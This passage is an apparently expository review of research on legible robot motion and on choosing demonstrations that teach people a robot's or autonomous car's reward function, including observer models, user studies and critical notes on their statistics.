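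To train the system, the researchers generated many smooth curves from the start to each goal, varying where and how far the curves bent. They ranked the curves by score and converted each rank to a label between −1 and 1. They then trained a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into a finished example through a series of small corrections, to produce a path for a requested label. A second diffusion model converts the path into the robot's actions.

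The potential ignores the effort the robot has already spent, so it shares a weakness with the squared-speed cost. With two goals, a point scores better the further it lies in the direction from the wrong goal to the right one, even if it is far past the right one. The sideways position in the worked example would again score best. The training data limit this problem because their curves stay within set bounds and the diffusion model imitates them.

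In simulated tasks where a robot reaches for one of two blocks, the system at its most legible setting matched an earlier diffusion method that could produce only highly legible motion. One measure rewards distance from the wrong block, especially early in the motion. For one of the two blocks in the flat version of the task, the new method scored 1.96, the earlier one 1.97, and an ordinary diffusion policy that ignored legibility 1.54. All three reached the block every time. Changing the legibility setting also changed the potential-based score smoothly. Shi and colleagues tested no human observers, so they have not shown that the setting affects what people understand. They describe motion at the zero setting as the most predictable, but that setting is the middle of the ranking, and whether people would expect the motion depends on which curves were in the training set.

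Persiani and Hellström apply legibility to sequences of distinct actions, such as loading a truck or stacking blocks. They write tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation that lists which facts are true at the start, what each action requires and what it changes. Many existing programs can find plans for tasks written this way, and the approach is useful because it needs no special planner. The paper appeared in 2026 but cites no research later than 2020, so it is a poor guide to recent planners.

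For each goal, the observer in this method compares the optimal plan with the best plan that includes the actions seen so far. Suppose a robot could reach either the kitchen or the office in ten actions. After its first few moves, the whole trip to the kitchen would still take ten actions, but the trip to the office would now take 14. Dividing the original number of actions by the new number gives 1 for the kitchen and 0.71 for the office. A Boltzmann formula turns these ratios into probabilities. With a temperature of 0.1, an observer who initially considered both goals equally likely would now give the kitchen a probability of about 0.95.

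To find a legible plan, the algorithm asks an ordinary planner for up to 200 different plans that reach the true goal. It scores each by how well the observer could identify the goal after every step, subtracts a penalty for length and picks the best. On nine standard planning domains, with ten problems from each and four candidate goals per problem, the price of legibility varied widely:

| Domain | Legibility gain, no penalty | Plan length, no penalty | Legibility gain, small penalty | Plan length, small penalty |
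|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 3.08× | 3.21× | 1.43× | 1.17× |
| Blocks world | 2.44× | 6.24× | 1.24× | 2.54× |
| Kitchen | 1.43× | 1.26× | 1.16× | 1.11× |
| Grid navigation | 1.03× | 1.35× | 1.00× | 1.22× |

All the figures are relative to the most efficient plan. Without a length penalty, the planner could raise the score in the blocks world and in logistics by repeating loops of actions that pointed to the goal, just as the unlimited arm could keep swinging outwards. The penalty limits this repetition, as the trust region limits the arm's motion. In the grid, making the plan a third longer barely improved legibility, so a robot there would do better to take the short route.

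The method can also allow for an observer who knows less than the robot. In one example, a scout robot searches a building while a commander follows it on a map that shows no obstacles. The robot chooses a route that makes its goal unmistakable on the commander's map, even though debris makes that route harder to travel. When Persiani and Hellström simulated observers who missed 80% of the actions and details, the unpenalised gain fell from 3.08 to 1.15 in a logistics domain but rose from 1.00 to 1.16 in an intrusion-detection domain. They could not predict which domains would benefit, and they left tests on human observers to future work.

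### Motion compared with lights, sounds and text

A robot with a speaker or a screen can announce where it is going. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) compared several signals on the same robot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot. The study recruited 210 people online, and each watched ten clips of about ten seconds from a set of 78. The clips showed Spot at a crossing, turning, passing a pedestrian or starting to move. After each clip, participants predicted what the robot would do next by choosing one of six options.

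With no signal, observers were right 14% of the time, no better than guessing. Body movements, such as leaning into a turn or crouching to give way, raised accuracy to 44%. Accuracy was 58% with lights, 82% with spoken phrases and 88% with text on the robot. Adding a second signal that agreed with the first did not improve accuracy for lights, speech or text.

Participants were less confident with body movement than with no signal, averaging about 4.2 rather than 4.7 on a scale from 1 to 7, although they were right three times as often. With speech or text, confidence was above 5.5. Someone who reads a robot's posture correctly but doubts the reading may still hesitate to act on it. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the signals.

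The comparison is somewhat unfair to motion. The clips kept Spot's path the same in each situation and added postures that no optimiser had chosen, so they did not test legible trajectories like Dragan and Srinivasa's. The text condition showed "TURNING LEFT" to people who were about to be asked which way the robot would turn. Cohen and colleagues also note that online videos may overstate how well text and sound work, because noise, awkward viewing angles and a mixture of languages interfere with them on a real street.

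A study at the Deutsches Museum in Munich shows how large this problem can be. In *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026) tested two ways for a wheeled robot to signal, a strip of coloured lights and a small humanoid robot mounted on top that turned its head, pointed and spoke. They analysed answers from 97 people who saw videos online and 139 visitors who saw the real robot. The average share of messages understood fell from 65% online to 35% in the museum, and the drop was steepest for the lights. The results for Spot and for Dragan and Srinivasa's moving dot both come from online videos.

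Across the two settings, 77% of answers correctly identified a coming turn when the humanoid announced it, compared with 33% when a yellow light swept along the strip like a car's indicator. The gap was much smaller for errors, which 91% of answers identified with the humanoid and 77% with a flashing red light. Most people already associate red with something going wrong, whereas the sweeping light seems harder to understand away from a road.

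Gestures without speech can be less clear than a light. When an obstacle blocked the robot, 77% of people took the red light to mean an error. With the humanoid, 54% gave the same answer when it pointed and spoke, but only 28% did when it gestured without speaking, and some people thought the gestures were just a request for attention. Schreiter and colleagues recommend simple lights to show the robot's status and a combination of signals to show where it is about to go. They did not test whether people could predict a turn from the robot's path alone.

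### When motion alone was enough

Motion worked without lights or words in a less demanding task, where people only had to get past the robot without having to name its goal. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026), 45 people walked back and forth along a laboratory hallway, two metres wide and just under six metres long, placing coloured stickers at each end. A wheeled robot travelled the other way and met them head-on six times in each trial.

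The researchers compared five ways of steering. One made the robot's destination legible, as in earlier work. In a hallway, driving straight towards one end rules out the other, so the most legible motion is also the most predictable one and doesn't help a pedestrian work out how to avoid a collision. Two others signalled which side the robot would pass on, one by keeping to a side picked at random and the other by adapting to the side the person seemed to be taking. A fourth method, Social Momentum, reinforced whichever way the robot and the person were already starting to move around each other. The fifth had no legibility term.

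Goyal and colleagues measured how long before the closest approach each encounter settled. They counted an encounter as settled from the moment the robot and the person were on course to pass with at least 0.8 metres between their centres.

| What the robot's motion signalled | Seconds before closest approach | Robot's share of the avoidance | Competence rating (1–9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing side, by Social Momentum | 1.63 | 23% | 5.75 |
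| Passing side, adapted to the person | 1.16 | 19% | 5.66 |
| Passing side, chosen at random | 1.22 | 18% | 5.05 |
| Nothing (no legibility term) | 0.28 | 14% | 5.05 |
| Destination | 0.08 | 9% | 4.62 |

Signalling a side gave people about a second more time. Signalling the destination was no better than signalling nothing, and people found the destination-signalling robot more mentally and physically demanding to walk past than the two adaptive robots. The choice of θ therefore matters, because a robot can make its goal clear without conveying the fact a person needs.

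The two adaptive methods may owe some of their high ratings to courtesy, since a robot that takes the side you leave free is pleasant to meet whether or not you can tell where it is going. The random-side method better separates the effect of courtesy from that of a readable signal. It ignored the person's preference and went against the usual passing side about half the time, yet encounters still settled almost a second earlier than with no signal. This timing is an imperfect measure of what people understood, because a robot that swerves early increases the clearance by itself, before the person has inferred anything. Participants' ratings of how quickly and accurately they could tell where the robot was going also did not differ between the five methods.

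In a second experiment, another 45 people walked the hallway while listening to a recorded passage and answering questions about it on a phone. Goyal and colleagues represent inattention by dividing the costs in the observer's formula by a number λ, which is larger for a more distracted person. It plays the same role as 1/β in the Boltzmann formula. In the worked example, raising λ from 1 to 2 would lower the probability of the left goal from 0.92, 0.95 and 0.94 to 0.77, 0.81 and 0.80. The robot in the experiment did not adjust λ, so the study tested whether ordinary legible motion still works when people are distracted.

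The distracted walkers slowed from 1.11 to 0.96 metres per second and reported about twice the mental demand. Legible motion helped, by the researchers' measures. Encounters settled 2.35 seconds before the closest approach with Social Momentum, 1.78 with the adaptive passing side and 0.81 with no legibility term. People also changed speed less abruptly beside the Social Momentum robot than beside the robot with no legibility term. The researchers had predicted that legible motion would help distracted people more than attentive ones, but found no evidence of this. The distracted participants also rated all three robots about equally, so a designer who relied on questionnaires would have missed the benefit.

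Motion is well suited to signalling how a robot will pass someone in a hallway because the only options are left and right, and the person can respond by stepping aside without putting the robot's intention into words. The conditions were also undemanding, since the robot moved at a third of a metre per second, about a third of the walkers' speed, and met one person at a time.

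## Choosing situations that reveal the robot's reward function

A robot passing someone in a hallway only has to convey whether it will go left or right. But a car's driving style affects thousands of choices, most of them in situations its passenger has never seen, so the passenger needs a rough sense of the reward function's weights. In 2017, Huang and colleagues set out to teach people these weights by showing them the car driving normally in selected traffic situations.

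The best situations depend on how the observer judges whether a trajectory fits a candidate θ. An observer who can spot every small departure from optimal driving needs very few examples, while a person who can't see or calculate departures that precisely needs more examples, and different ones. Most of the work therefore went into modelling the observer.

### Ruling out weights from single choices

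Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, developed the strictest observer model, exact inference, for teaching machines. Their learner assumes that when a demonstrator takes action a in state s, no alternative action b would have been better. Let μ(s, a) be the list of discounted feature totals that the demonstrator collects by taking a and then carrying on as usual. Multiplying each total by its weight and adding up the results gives the value of the action, θ · μ(s, a). Every choice the learner sees then produces one inequality for each alternative:

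θ · [μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)] ≥ 0

Each inequality divides the space of possible weights in two along a flat boundary, and the learner discards the side that violates it. The true weights lie somewhere in the region that satisfies every inequality.

The most informative situations are those in which the robot's options are almost equally good. In the merging example, let the weight be −1 for each second lost and −c for cutting in. If merging behind the other car loses k seconds, the car waits when k is less than c and cuts in when k is more than c. Suppose c is 5. A passenger who sees the car accept a delay of half a second learns only that c is at least 0.5, which is true of nearly any car. But a passenger who sees it accept a delay of 4.9 seconds and cut in to avoid one of 5.1 learns that c is between 4.9 and 5.1.

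Cakmak and Lopes's algorithm chose such near-ties on small grid maps. In one task, a robot could reach its target by a short path over high-penalty dark squares or a long path over low-penalty light ones, and the algorithm started the demonstration where the two paths' total penalties were almost equal. To compare demonstrations, it drew random weights from a fixed range and calculated the share that satisfied all the inequalities. To perform equally well, a machine learner needed about 16 times as many demonstrations from random starting squares as from chosen ones on one map, and eight times as many on another.

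People rarely find these situations without help. Cakmak and Lopes also asked 80 people online to choose demonstrations for a machine learner. Only five of the 40 who got no advice gave an optimal set, compared with 17 of the 40 who read a short explanation that a path is more informative if other paths from the same area are also good options. Demonstrations were more informative on average with the advice in all four tasks, but the difference was statistically significant in only one.

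Huang and colleagues apply the same test to whole trajectories. In their driving simulator, speed and steering vary continuously, so a small change in the weights usually produces a slightly different best trajectory. The algorithm found one situation in which every wrong candidate would produce a trajectory at least slightly different from that of the true weights, θ*. An exact observer could rule out everything except θ* from that example, so the algorithm showed only that one. A human passenger would probably miss such a small difference and could hardly learn a driving style this way.

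### Five observers who make allowances

The approximate observers that Huang describes are more forgiving. Let ξ* be the trajectory that people see and ξ_θ the one that a car with weights θ would have driven in the same situation. The observer judges θ by the distance d between the two, in one of two ways:

- **Deterministic effect:** P(ξ* | θ) ∝ 1 if d ≤ τ, and 0 otherwise
- **Probabilistic effect:** P(ξ* | θ) ∝ exp(−β d)

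A deterministic observer still eliminates candidates but tolerates differences up to τ. A probabilistic observer never eliminates any, but gives a candidate less weight the further its trajectory is from the one shown. The parameter β again sets how strict the observer is.

The distance itself can take three forms:

- **Reward:** d = R(ξ_θ; θ) − R(ξ*; θ), the reward that a car with weights θ would give up by driving as the real car did.
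- **Euclidean:** d = (1/T) Σ ‖x_θ(t) − x*(t)‖, the average gap over T time steps between the positions of the two cars.
- **Strategy:** d = 0 if both trajectories are of the same type, such as merging behind, and infinity if they are not.

Exact inference is the deterministic observer with the reward distance and a tolerance of zero. Combining the two effects with the three distances gives five distinct approximate models rather than six, because one of the distances can only be zero or infinite and so gives the same result with either effect.

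The three distances can lead to quite different conclusions. Suppose people see the car slow down and merge well behind another car, and consider three wrong candidate reward functions that would have made it drive differently. The numbers below are made up. The deterministic observers tolerate differences of up to 0.5 units of reward or five metres.

| What the wrong candidate would have done | Reward given up | Average gap | Exact observer | Reward observer | Euclidean observer | Strategy observer |
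|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge behind, slightly closer | 0.1 | 2 m | Rules out | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| Merge in front, with only a slight preference for it | 0.1 | 15 m | Rules out | Keeps | Rules out | Rules out |
| Merge behind, almost touching the other car | 3 | 8 m | Rules out | Rules out | Rules out | Keeps |

The reward observer confuses manoeuvres that would earn a car about the same reward, even if they look very different, while the Euclidean observer confuses manoeuvres that look similar. The strategy observer does not distinguish a considerate merge from an alarming one, as long as the car ends up behind the other car in both.

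The probabilistic reward model is the Boltzmann observer again. It also matches maximum-entropy IRL, an algorithm from 2008 for inferring rewards from imperfect demonstrations, in which P(ξ | θ) ∝ exp[β R(ξ; θ)]. Substituting the reward distance into Huang's formula gives

exp(−β d) = exp[β R(ξ*; θ)] / exp[β R(ξ_θ; θ)]

For any given θ, the denominator is the same whatever people see, so the two formulas give all trajectories the same relative probabilities. But in maximum-entropy IRL the noise comes from a demonstrator who makes mistakes, while Huang assumes a flawless car and attributes the noise to an observer who cannot quite tell that it is flawless.

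The match is exact only if the likelihoods are rescaled so that the probabilities of all possible trajectories under each θ add up to 1. Huang left this step out of her experiments because it made very little difference to the results. It would also make little difference on the small grid with the made-up distances, where skipping it would change the likelihood of going round the grey squares from 0.97 to 1 for the true weights and from 0.09 to 0.10 for the closest rival.

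To set τ and β, Huang tried powers of ten from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵ and kept the value that led the algorithm to show the most distinct examples, provided that the examples after the first raised the probability of θ* by at least 0.1. She reasoned that people can learn from examples but need several. She did not use human data to choose the values, so if people learn poorly from one of the five models' examples, the cause may be a poorly chosen tolerance rather than a poor notion of distance.

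### Picking one example at a time

Testing every possible set of situations would take far too long, so the algorithm is greedy. It starts with a belief that gives every candidate the same probability. For each available situation, it calculates the probability the observer would assign to θ* after seeing the car's optimal trajectory. It adds the situation with the highest result to the lesson, updates the belief and repeats. It stops after ten examples, or sooner if no further example would help. This takes less than a minute when the optimal trajectories are worked out in advance.

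A greedy choice can miss the best combination. Suppose there are six wrong candidates, numbered 1 to 6, and three situations. Situation A rules out 1, 2, 3 and 4, situation B rules out 1, 2 and 5, and situation C rules out 3, 4 and 6. The greedy algorithm picks A first because it eliminates the most candidates, and then either B or C eliminates only one more. After these two examples, one wrong candidate remains, and the observer gives θ* a probability of 1/2. Showing B and C instead would have eliminated all six.

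For deterministic observers who start with equal probabilities, greedy selection has a guaranteed minimum performance. A situation rules out the same candidates whenever people see it, but earlier situations may already have eliminated some of them, so showing it later never eliminates more candidates and may eliminate fewer. Mathematicians call this property of diminishing returns submodularity. A 1978 theorem shows that when a total has this property and never falls as items are added, greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best set of the same size could. Cakmak and Lopes used the theorem for their teaching algorithm, and Huang and colleagues used it for theirs.

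Both papers state the guarantee loosely. Cakmak and Lopes write it for the negative of the share of weights that remain. Taken literally, their version would require the greedy set to leave at most 6.3% of the weights when the best set leaves 10%, which is impossible. The bound does hold for the share eliminated. The 2017 driving paper claims diminishing returns for the probability of θ*, but this probability can rise faster as more candidates are eliminated. With 1,000 candidates, eliminating 998 of the 999 wrong ones raises it from 0.001 to 0.5, and eliminating the last one raises it by another 0.5. Huang's thesis fixes the argument by counting eliminated candidates instead.

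Even with this guarantee, the observer may end up understanding the car poorly. If the best set eliminates all 999 wrong candidates, the theorem guarantees only that the greedy set eliminates at least 632. If it eliminated only 632, 368 candidates would remain and the probability of θ* would be about 0.3%. The greedy set may do much better. The theorem does not cover the probabilistic observers.

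### The driving study

Huang and colleagues tried the method on a simulated motorway with three lanes and one other car. The autonomous car always starts in the middle lane at the same speed, and its goal is either to move into the right-hand lane or to continue ahead. Varying this goal and the other car's position and speed produced 21,216 situations.

| Type of situation | The car's possible strategies | Number of situations |
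|---|---|---|
| Merging: the other car is in the right-hand lane, where the car needs to go | Speed up and merge in front, or slow down and merge behind | 3,536 |
| Braking: the other car is ahead in the same lane | Stay behind it, or change lanes and pass | 1,768 |
| Tailgating: the other car is behind in the same lane | Speed up, or change lanes to let it go by | 1,768 |
| Other | Reach the goal without having to deal with the other car | 14,144 |

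The reward function has five features: closeness to the other car, acceleration, deviation from the starting speed, turning and distance from the goal. The researchers chose true weights for a car that is not especially careful about keeping its distance. They then sampled 1,000 candidate reward functions for the imagined observer to choose between.

The researchers recruited 191 people through Mechanical Turk and assigned each to one of six groups, one for exact inference and one for each approximate model. They excluded 30 people as inattentive because they could not name the car's two possible goals at the end, which left 161, or about 27 per group. Participants watched the examples their group's model had selected, then saw six new situations, one for each of the two strategies in merging, braking and tailgating. Each situation showed four trajectories, two per strategy, and participants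 picked the one they thought best matched the car's driving style.

Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how closely each trajectory matched. The researchers combined choice and rating into a confidence score, in which confidence is positive for a right answer and negative for a wrong one. A wrong answer scores −6 with a confidence of 6, but −2 with a confidence of 2. This scoring suits a safety driver, for whom a confident mistake is worse than a hesitant one.

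The score can be hard to interpret, because it can rise when people become less sure of their wrong answers, even if they get no more right. The group averages in Huang's charts lie between −2.5 and 1.5. A person who always gives a confidence of 5 would score −2.5 by guessing at random and 1.5 by getting 65% of answers right, so even the best lessons left people making many mistakes.

The deterministic Euclidean model produced the best lesson, and its group scored significantly higher than the exact-inference group (p = 0.025). Accuracy alone showed a similar pattern across the models. Most of the other approximate models did little better than exact inference, although they showed more examples. Across the five approximate models, scores were highest with Euclidean distance and lowest with reward distance, but the effect of distance was borderline (p = 0.07). Deterministic and probabilistic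 updating did not differ significantly.

A likely explanation for the ranking is that participants could see where the car went but had to work out the reward for themselves. If so, that would be a problem for the standard theory, because the Boltzmann observer measures distance by reward. But the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard, and badly chosen tolerances in the two reward models could also explain the ranking.

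The comparison with exact inference has a similar weakness. Huang and colleagues predicted that allowing for approximate inference would help, but they did not predict which of the five models would do so, and they chose the best-scoring one to test after seeing the results. The best of five groups is more likely to score well by chance than a group chosen in advance. Multiplying the p-value by five, a standard but cautious correction, gives 0.125.

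### Random situations are hard to beat

Exact inference is a weak baseline because it gives people a single example. The more practical comparison is with a passenger who sees whatever happens. For this comparison, Huang and colleagues recruited another 33 people, kept 28, and showed them the car's optimal driving in eight randomly chosen situations. People who saw examples chosen by the best approximate model scored higher than this group, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.23). Exact inference seemed to do worse than random situations.

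The random group had an easier learning task than a real passenger would. A third of the simulated situations force the car to deal with another vehicle, so eight random ones contain between two and three such encounters on average, whereas eight random minutes on a real motorway might contain none. The study therefore leaves open whether chosen situations work better than ordinary riding, the most important comparison for shortening familiarisation.

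To avoid testing an unusually good or bad random sequence, the researchers generated 1,000, ranked them by how well each would teach an exact observer, and used the median one. This ranking may not have separated the sequences much. In Huang's simulations, even a random sequence taught an exact observer perfectly, and if that was typical, a large share of the 1,000 tied for first. All 28 people saw the same eight situations, so the result still depends partly on which sequence the researchers used.

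### Seeing one strategy and not the other

When Huang and colleagues looked at individual test questions, they found that people did well on a strategy if they had seen an example of it. People who had seen only the opposite strategy did worse than those who had seen neither. For example, people who had seen the car merge in front but never behind tended to think that it always merged in front.

An observer who was inferring weights would not make this mistake. Suppose a passenger knows that c is between 0 and 10 and considers every value equally likely. The passenger puts the chance that the car will accept a two-second delay at 80%, because it will do so whenever c is above 2. Then the car cuts in to avoid an eight-second delay, so c must be below 8. The chance that it will accept a two-second delay falls only to 75%. An ideal observer would still expect the car to wait, while many people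 in the study would now expect it to cut in.

To measure this effect, the researchers counted the "helpful" examples for each strategy. If people saw the strategy at least once, the count is the number of times they saw it. Otherwise, the count is negative, with one subtracted for each time they saw the opposite strategy. After three merges behind and none in front, merging behind has a count of 3 and merging in front has a count of −3. Showing one merge of each kind would give both strategies a count of 1, with two examples instead of three.

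The number of helpful examples correlated strongly with confidence scores (r = 0.83), while the total number of examples hardly correlated with them (r = 0.03). A longer lesson was therefore better only if it included more helpful examples.

The correlation of 0.83 makes the effect look more consistent than it is, because each data point is a group's average on one test question. Averaging removes the differences between people, so the correlation for individuals would be lower. The p-value of 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ is consistent with about 42 data points, or seven groups with six questions each. The researchers also defined the helpful count after seeing the pattern it describes, and the groups differed in other ways besides the strategies they saw. Still, a correlation this strong is unlikely to be pure chance, and the mistake behind it is easy to make, because someone who has only seen a car behave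 one way in a merge has no obvious reason to think it might behave differently.

People may have compared each new situation with the examples they remembered, instead of working out what the car valued. They may also have decided on a strategy first and then on the details, which would require them to have seen each strategy. In the 2019 journal version, Huang and colleagues conclude that their observer models do not fully capture how people extrapolate from examples, and propose a hybrid model that combines reward inference with memory.

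### Adding the missing strategies

Coverage means showing at least one example of each strategy the car may adopt. Its importance was not a complete surprise, since Huang, Held and colleagues, in *Enabling Robots to Communicate Reward Functions*, a workshop abstract, had already named it alongside noisy inference. In the full method, the researchers add a term to the quantity that the algorithm maximises:

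P(θ* | examples) + ν × (number of strategies with at least one example)

The switch ν stays at 0 as long as new examples noticeably raise the probability of θ*. Once they no longer do, ν changes to 1, and the algorithm adds examples of the strategies that are still missing. Among the examples of a missing strategy, it picks the most informative one according to the observer model.

The researchers recruited 63 more people to test two new lessons and kept 53 of them. One lesson added coverage to the deterministic Euclidean model, and the other showed one randomly chosen example of each of the eight strategies, including two uneventful ones. The researchers compared the two new groups with the earlier random and Euclidean groups.

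| Lesson | Compared with eight random situations |
|---|---|
| Deterministic Euclidean model | p = 0.23 |
| Random examples, one of each strategy | p = 0.159 |
| Deterministic Euclidean model with coverage | p = 0.049 |

The combined lesson had the highest average score, which makes sense. People learn from coverage that the car sometimes merges in front and sometimes behind, but they still need a sense of the weights to know which it will do in a given gap. However, the table does not show that coverage and the observer model are both necessary. Groups with quite similar scores can produce p-values of 0.049 and 0.159, so the researchers would have to compare the two coverage lessons directly to show that the observer model adds something to coverage.

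The p-value of 0.049 is also not corrected for multiple tests, as Huang acknowledges. Multiplying it by three, for the three lessons in the table, gives 0.147. The researchers did not randomly assign participants to the groups in a single experiment. They recruited the random group after the main study and the coverage groups after that, and people on Mechanical Turk can differ from one batch to the next.

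The 2017 paper and the thesis both report a borderline overall benefit from coverage, F(1,107) = 1.82, p = .07, but the F and p values are inconsistent, so neither is safe to cite as it stands. With those degrees of freedom, an F value of 1.82 gives a p-value of about .18. A t value of 1.82 would give about .07, so the researchers may have printed a t value as an F. If the F value is correct, there is little evidence of an overall effect.

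The driving studies are promising but weak evidence that this method teaches people better than chance encounters do, because none of the p-values for the group comparisons would stay below 0.05 after a conservative correction for multiple comparisons. Everyone also learned the same driving style from the same simulator, with only one other car on the road. No group took the test without a lesson, so it is unclear how much of the participants' success came from their own experience of traffic. The evidence that one-sided examples mislead people is stronger, because the pattern appears across all the groups and does not depend on showing that one group did better than the others.

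A designer can act on that finding without trusting any of the five observer models, by checking that a demonstration includes both sides of each choice the car might face. This requires a list of the car's possible strategies. Huang wrote hers by hand for a straight road with one other car, and suggests that software could group similar trajectories instead. In city traffic the list would be much longer, and a lesson that covered all of it could take as long as the familiarisation it was meant to replace. To save time, later methods check what a person has understood before choosing the next example.

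## Where models of the observer go wrong

The driving lessons could only be as good as the algorithm's model of the observer. In that model, the observer noticed the same five features as the car's reward function, discarded wrong candidates at a fixed rate, predicted the car's behaviour from its reward weights alone, and took every example as ordinary driving. Real passengers may differ in all four ways. Huang examined the first two with simulated observers and the third with ratings from her user studies. Psychologists have studied the fourth in people who watch other people.

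### Features the observer misses or adds

Someone watching a car on video may not notice how sharply it brakes. Huang simulated observers who ignored either acceleration or turning, and gave them the lessons she had designed for observers who noticed all five features. They learned much less, and exact observers learned from almost none of the lessons.

Adding hard braking to the merging example shows why. Suppose a car has weights of −1 for each second lost, −5 for cutting in and −4 for braking hard. Merging behind another car would lose three seconds and require hard braking, for a score of −7, so the car cuts in and scores −5. A passenger who doesn't know that braking counts sees the car cut in to save three seconds, and concludes that its penalty for cutting in is below 3. The passenger has ruled out the true penalty of 5, and seeing the same manoeuvre again will reinforce the mistake.

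This kind of mismatch was common in Huang's lessons. An otherwise identical car that really ignored acceleration would have driven differently in 50% of the situations she had selected and used a different strategy in 21%. For turning, the figures were 50% and 14%.

Huang then reversed the mismatch by removing a feature from the car's reward function. She chose new lessons and gave them to observers who still considered all five features. These observers learned as well as those whose features matched the car's. An observer with an extra feature can still explain everything the car does by considering a weight of zero for that feature, but an observer who is missing a feature has no equivalent option.

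The second result also depends on a lenient measure. Huang counted a candidate as correct if its weights on the shared features were right, whatever weight it gave to the extra one, and recorded the highest probability that the observer gave to any correct candidate. Suppose the car has no penalty for hard braking, but a passenger who is sure of the right penalty for cutting in, 5, also believes there is a penalty of 1 for hard braking. By Huang's measure, this passenger is fully taught. But if merging behind means braking hard and losing 4.5 seconds, the passenger expects waiting to score −5.5 and cutting in to score −5, and so predicts that the car will cut in. The car will actually wait, because without the braking penalty waiting scores −4.5. Huang acknowledges that designers may not be equally happy with all these beliefs in practice.

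She also suggests that the real participants overlooked acceleration. The lesson from the deterministic Euclidean model worked best for simulated observers who ignored acceleration, as it had for people. This is weak evidence, because lessons based on Euclidean distance also worked well for many kinds of simulated observer who noticed every feature.

Telling passengers which features matter can fail for the same reason. *Show or Tell?* (2020) used a cooperative teaching game to compare language with demonstration when teacher and learner perceive things differently. The mismatch harmed teaching by language more than teaching by demonstration, although demonstrations were less likely to convey nuance. A passenger who can't feel the car accelerate may learn little from being told that it avoids sharp acceleration. Huang notes that acceleration would be much more obvious in a driving simulator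 with force feedback.

People also form beliefs about a robot that no set of reward weights can represent. For *Can You See How I Learn?* (2025), Hilpert, Hou and colleagues interviewed nine people who had watched a robot learn, then ran a second study with 34 participants. The interviewees drew conclusions about the robot's goals, what it knew, how it made decisions and how it learned.

### Observers who are slow to rule things out

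Huang next changed how readily the simulated observers discarded candidates. The more cautious observers had twice the tolerance τ, or half the strictness β, that the algorithm assumed. Their probability for θ* stayed close to zero whichever lesson they saw. Observers who were less cautious by the same factor generally learned well from the lessons based on reward or Euclidean distance, but not from random situations or from the single example chosen for an exact observer.

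A factor of two can matter this much because β appears in an exponent and there are 999 wrong candidates. Suppose D is the total distance between the trajectories in a lesson and those a wrong candidate would have produced, and βD is 10 for every wrong candidate. The probability of θ* after the lesson is then 1/(1 + 999e⁻¹⁰), or 0.96. Halving β lowers it to 1/(1 + 999e⁻⁵), or 0.13, while doubling β raises it to almost 1.

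A designer is unlikely to know a passenger's β this precisely. Huang tried only powers of ten, so her chosen values could easily have been off by more than a factor of two. Her selection rule also favoured values that required many examples, which may have left the imagined observer close to the point where lessons stop working. Passengers' attention also varies, and Goyal and colleagues in effect represent distraction as a lower β. The simulations suggest that assuming too much caution is safer than assuming too little, though it makes the lesson longer.

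### Comparing a new situation with remembered ones

The harm done by one-sided examples suggested to Huang that participants were not predicting the car from its reward weights alone. An observer who did so would average over all the candidates to judge how likely a trajectory ξ is in a new situation:

P_inference(ξ) ∝ Σ b(θ) × P(ξ | θ)

A person might instead recall similar situations and expect the car to do what it did then. Psychologists call this an exemplar model, and have used it to explain how people sort things into categories. Let E be the new situation, and let Eᵢ and ξᵢ be the situation and trajectory in the i-th remembered example. Then

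P_memory(ξ) ∝ Σ g_E(E, Eᵢ) × g_T(ξ, ξᵢ)

Here g_E measures the similarity of the situations and g_T the similarity of the trajectories. Huang set g_E to 1 for situations of the same type, such as two merges, and to 0 otherwise. She set g_T to 0 for trajectories with different strategies and otherwise made it depend on the Euclidean distance between them. (The thesis prints the distance itself, which would make a trajectory more likely the less it resembled the remembered one. Her description calls for a score that falls with distance.)

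Her hybrid model takes the smaller of the two predictions:

P_hybrid(ξ) ∝ min[P_inference(ξ), P_memory(ξ)]

The hybrid observer expects a trajectory only if both inference and memory support it. For the passenger who saw the car cut in to avoid an eight-second delay, inference alone still gave a 75% chance that the car would accept a two-second delay. But the passenger doesn't remember the car merging behind another, so that strategy has zero probability under memory and therefore under the hybrid model. People in the study made the same mistake. A passenger who has seen both kinds of merge can imagine either, and the inferred weights then determine which is more likely in a particular gap.

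Participants rated how well a trajectory matched the car's driving style. Huang averaged the ratings from everyone who had seen the same lesson and compared each model's predictions with those averages.

| Observer model | Correlation with ratings | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Inference only (five versions) | 0.34 to 0.40 | 12% to 16% |
| Exemplars only | 0.40 | 16% |
| Hybrid (with each version) | 0.40 to 0.61 | 16% to 37% |

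The best hybrid is a clear improvement, while the worst does no better than memory alone. But Huang designed the hybrid after seeing the effect of one-sided examples and tested it on ratings from the same studies, so some of its advantage may disappear with new participants or another driving task. Even the best version leaves most of the variation between group averages unexplained.

As an alternative to the memory explanation, Huang suggests that people may infer reward functions that change with the situation. For example, they might infer that a car puts safety first when merging and speed first when someone tailgates it. Such an observer would also need examples from each kind of traffic, and the correlations do not rule out this explanation.

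### Showing and doing

All the observers so far interpret a trajectory as ordinary behaviour, even when someone chose it to inform them. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho and colleagues model the demonstrator's side of this. Their starting point is an agent who is simply doing a task and follows the Boltzmann formula, which gives each trajectory a probability P_do(ξ | θ). A literal observer applies Bayes' rule to that probability and reaches the belief b′(θ | ξ). A demonstrator who wants to show θ anticipates this belief and favours trajectories that make it accurate:

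P_show(ξ | θ) = b′(θ | ξ)^α / Σ b′(θ | ξ′)^α

The sum runs over all available trajectories. At α = 0, the demonstrator chooses at random. At α = 1, the demonstrator is twice as likely to choose a trajectory that gives the observer twice as much confidence in the truth. As α grows without limit, the demonstrator always picks the most informative trajectory, as Huang's planner does.

In both experiments, people who had to show a task behaved broadly as the model predicts. The exception was in the first experiment, where the model predicted no difference between showing and doing for one of the three goals, in the lower right corner. People who were showing made an average of 0.83 swerving trips to that goal, compared with 0.26 for people who were just doing the task, perhaps to make their final approach look more direct.

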